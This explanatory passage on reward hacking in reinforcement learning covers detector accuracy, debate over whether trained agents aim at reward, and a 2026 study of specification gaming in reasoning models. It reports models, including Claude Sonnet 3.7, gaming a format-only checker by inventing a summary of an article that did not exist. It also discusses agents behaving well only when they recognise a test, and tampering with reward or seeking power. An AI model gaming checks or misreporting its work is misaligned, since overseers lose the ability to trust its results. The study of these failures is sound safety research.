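An evaluator is whatever turns behaviour into a score, such as a reward function, a sensor or a language model acting as judge. An evaluator stress test changes something that shouldn't affect the score, such as the layout of a written answer, and checks whether the score changes. If it does, agents may be able to raise their scores without doing the task better.

*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) reports a precision of 78.4% and a recall of 81.7% for detecting reward hacking. These figures need care because different versions of the paper attribute them to different methods. The first version presents them as the result of six automatic detectors, which look for signs such as impossible scores, sudden jumps in reward, unusual sequences of actions, and training reward that rises without progress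 on the true objective. A later version attributes them to evaluator stress tests.

Shihab and colleagues ran the detectors on 15 environments and five algorithms. The precision and recall figures come from 2,156 episodes that three experts labelled as hacking or not. Precision is the share of flagged episodes that involved hacking, and recall is the share of hacking episodes that the detectors flagged.

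The detectors missed nearly one hacking episode in five, and more than a fifth of their alarms were false. False alarms would make up a larger share of the total where hacking is rarer. If a fifth of the labelled episodes involved hacking, the precision and recall imply that the detectors wrongly flagged about 5.6% of the episodes without hacking. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, only about 13% of alarms would be real in a new training run where 1% of episodes involved hacking.

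The detector for specification gaming also needs a measure of the true objective, and several other detectors learn what is normal from earlier behaviour. If agents game the reward from the beginning, these detectors could treat the exploit as normal. Teams would probably cause more false alarms, because an agent may act in new ways only in response to what its partners have learned.

### Do trained agents aim at reward?

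Training changes an agent in ways that tend to raise its return, but researchers disagree about whether the trained agent itself aims at reward and would look for new ways to get it.

In the 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that training an agent with reward doesn't necessarily make it pursue reward. In his account, reward strengthens whatever processes inside the agent led to it. Rewarding a maze agent for opening chests makes it more likely to repeat the decisions that led it to open them. The agent may come to value chests, keys or something else, and it needn't have any notion of reward.

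The argument for treating trained agents as reward maximisers is that further training should remove goals that reduce return. For example, an agent that values keys loses return in any training maze where keys are plentiful, so training on enough different mazes should correct it. An agent that aims at reward itself never loses return in this way, and an agent capable enough to understand its own training might learn to do this. Knox quotes a warning that advanced planning systems that aim to maximise reward might tamper with the reward, seek power or remove people who stand in the way, and that tests can't establish that such systems are safe. Knox presents better reward specification as part of the work needed to deal with these risks.

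*Reward Function Design*, an essay on how rewards shape what agents want, describes agents that choose between plans using a learned estimate of value, without consulting the reward function. Training pulls this estimate towards the reward, but the two can differ in situations the agent hasn't met. The essay compares this with people who avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, even though taking it would be rewarding. An agent with too little training is left with the wrong goal, but too much training fits its motivations so closely to the reward that it exploits the reward's errors.

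Most of the experiments with game-playing agents don't show whether the agents pursue reward itself. The maze agent collected keys that earned it nothing, which fits Turner's account, but it was a small network with no information about how its reward worked. The StarCraft agents gave up winning and let shields recover, which earned them more reward. A reward maximiser would do this, but Turner's account also predicts it, because letting shields recover led to reward and so became more likely. A better test would put an agent in an unfamiliar situation where it can find out how the scoring works and then choose whether to exploit it.

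Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight tests of this kind for language models. In one, the model has to complete several tasks, but the file for one task is empty. The model can read the program that will check its work, which checks only that the answer is in the right format. In one example, Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the program and then invented a summary of an article that didn't exist. All the leading models they tested, mostly from 2025, gamed the specification at least some of the time in most of the tests.

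They also compared four pairs of openly available models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. Gaming rose in all four pairs, by 32% to 170%. The average rise was 301% in the coding tests and 43% in the others. The training had included coding problems, so the larger rise in coding fits the view that training strengthened particular habits. The rise elsewhere suggests that something more general also changed. Part of the increase may only reflect greater ability, because before this training some models couldn't get far enough in the harder tests to exploit them.

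Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also varied how much the models reasoned before acting. More reasoning should increase gaming if it is deliberate, but might reduce it if it is a reflex that the model can reconsider. All six models gamed more at high reasoning effort than at low, but the error ranges overlapped for three of them. The two Claude models gamed as much or more with no reasoning, which is hard to explain if gaming always comes from deliberate planning.

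Telling the models to skip any task they couldn't solve greatly reduced invented answers in the test with the empty file. The rate fell below 3% for every model except Grok 4, where it fell to 7%. A model that aimed only to pass the check would have kept inventing answers, but the instruction may also have changed what the models expected to be scored on. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues say they can't determine how much of the gaming comes from exploits that training reinforced and how much comes from the general style of reasoning that training produces.

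The answer affects how far a designer can trust the other checks. *Reward Function Design* argues that a learning agent can't distinguish a penalty for lying from a penalty for being caught lying. An agent that pursues reward and recognises a test could therefore behave well only during the test. In the 2026 experiments, models remarked extremely rarely that they might be in an evaluation, but a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. This mainly concerns teams of language models, since agents in StarCraft or Overcooked see only the state of the game and have no description of how they are scored.
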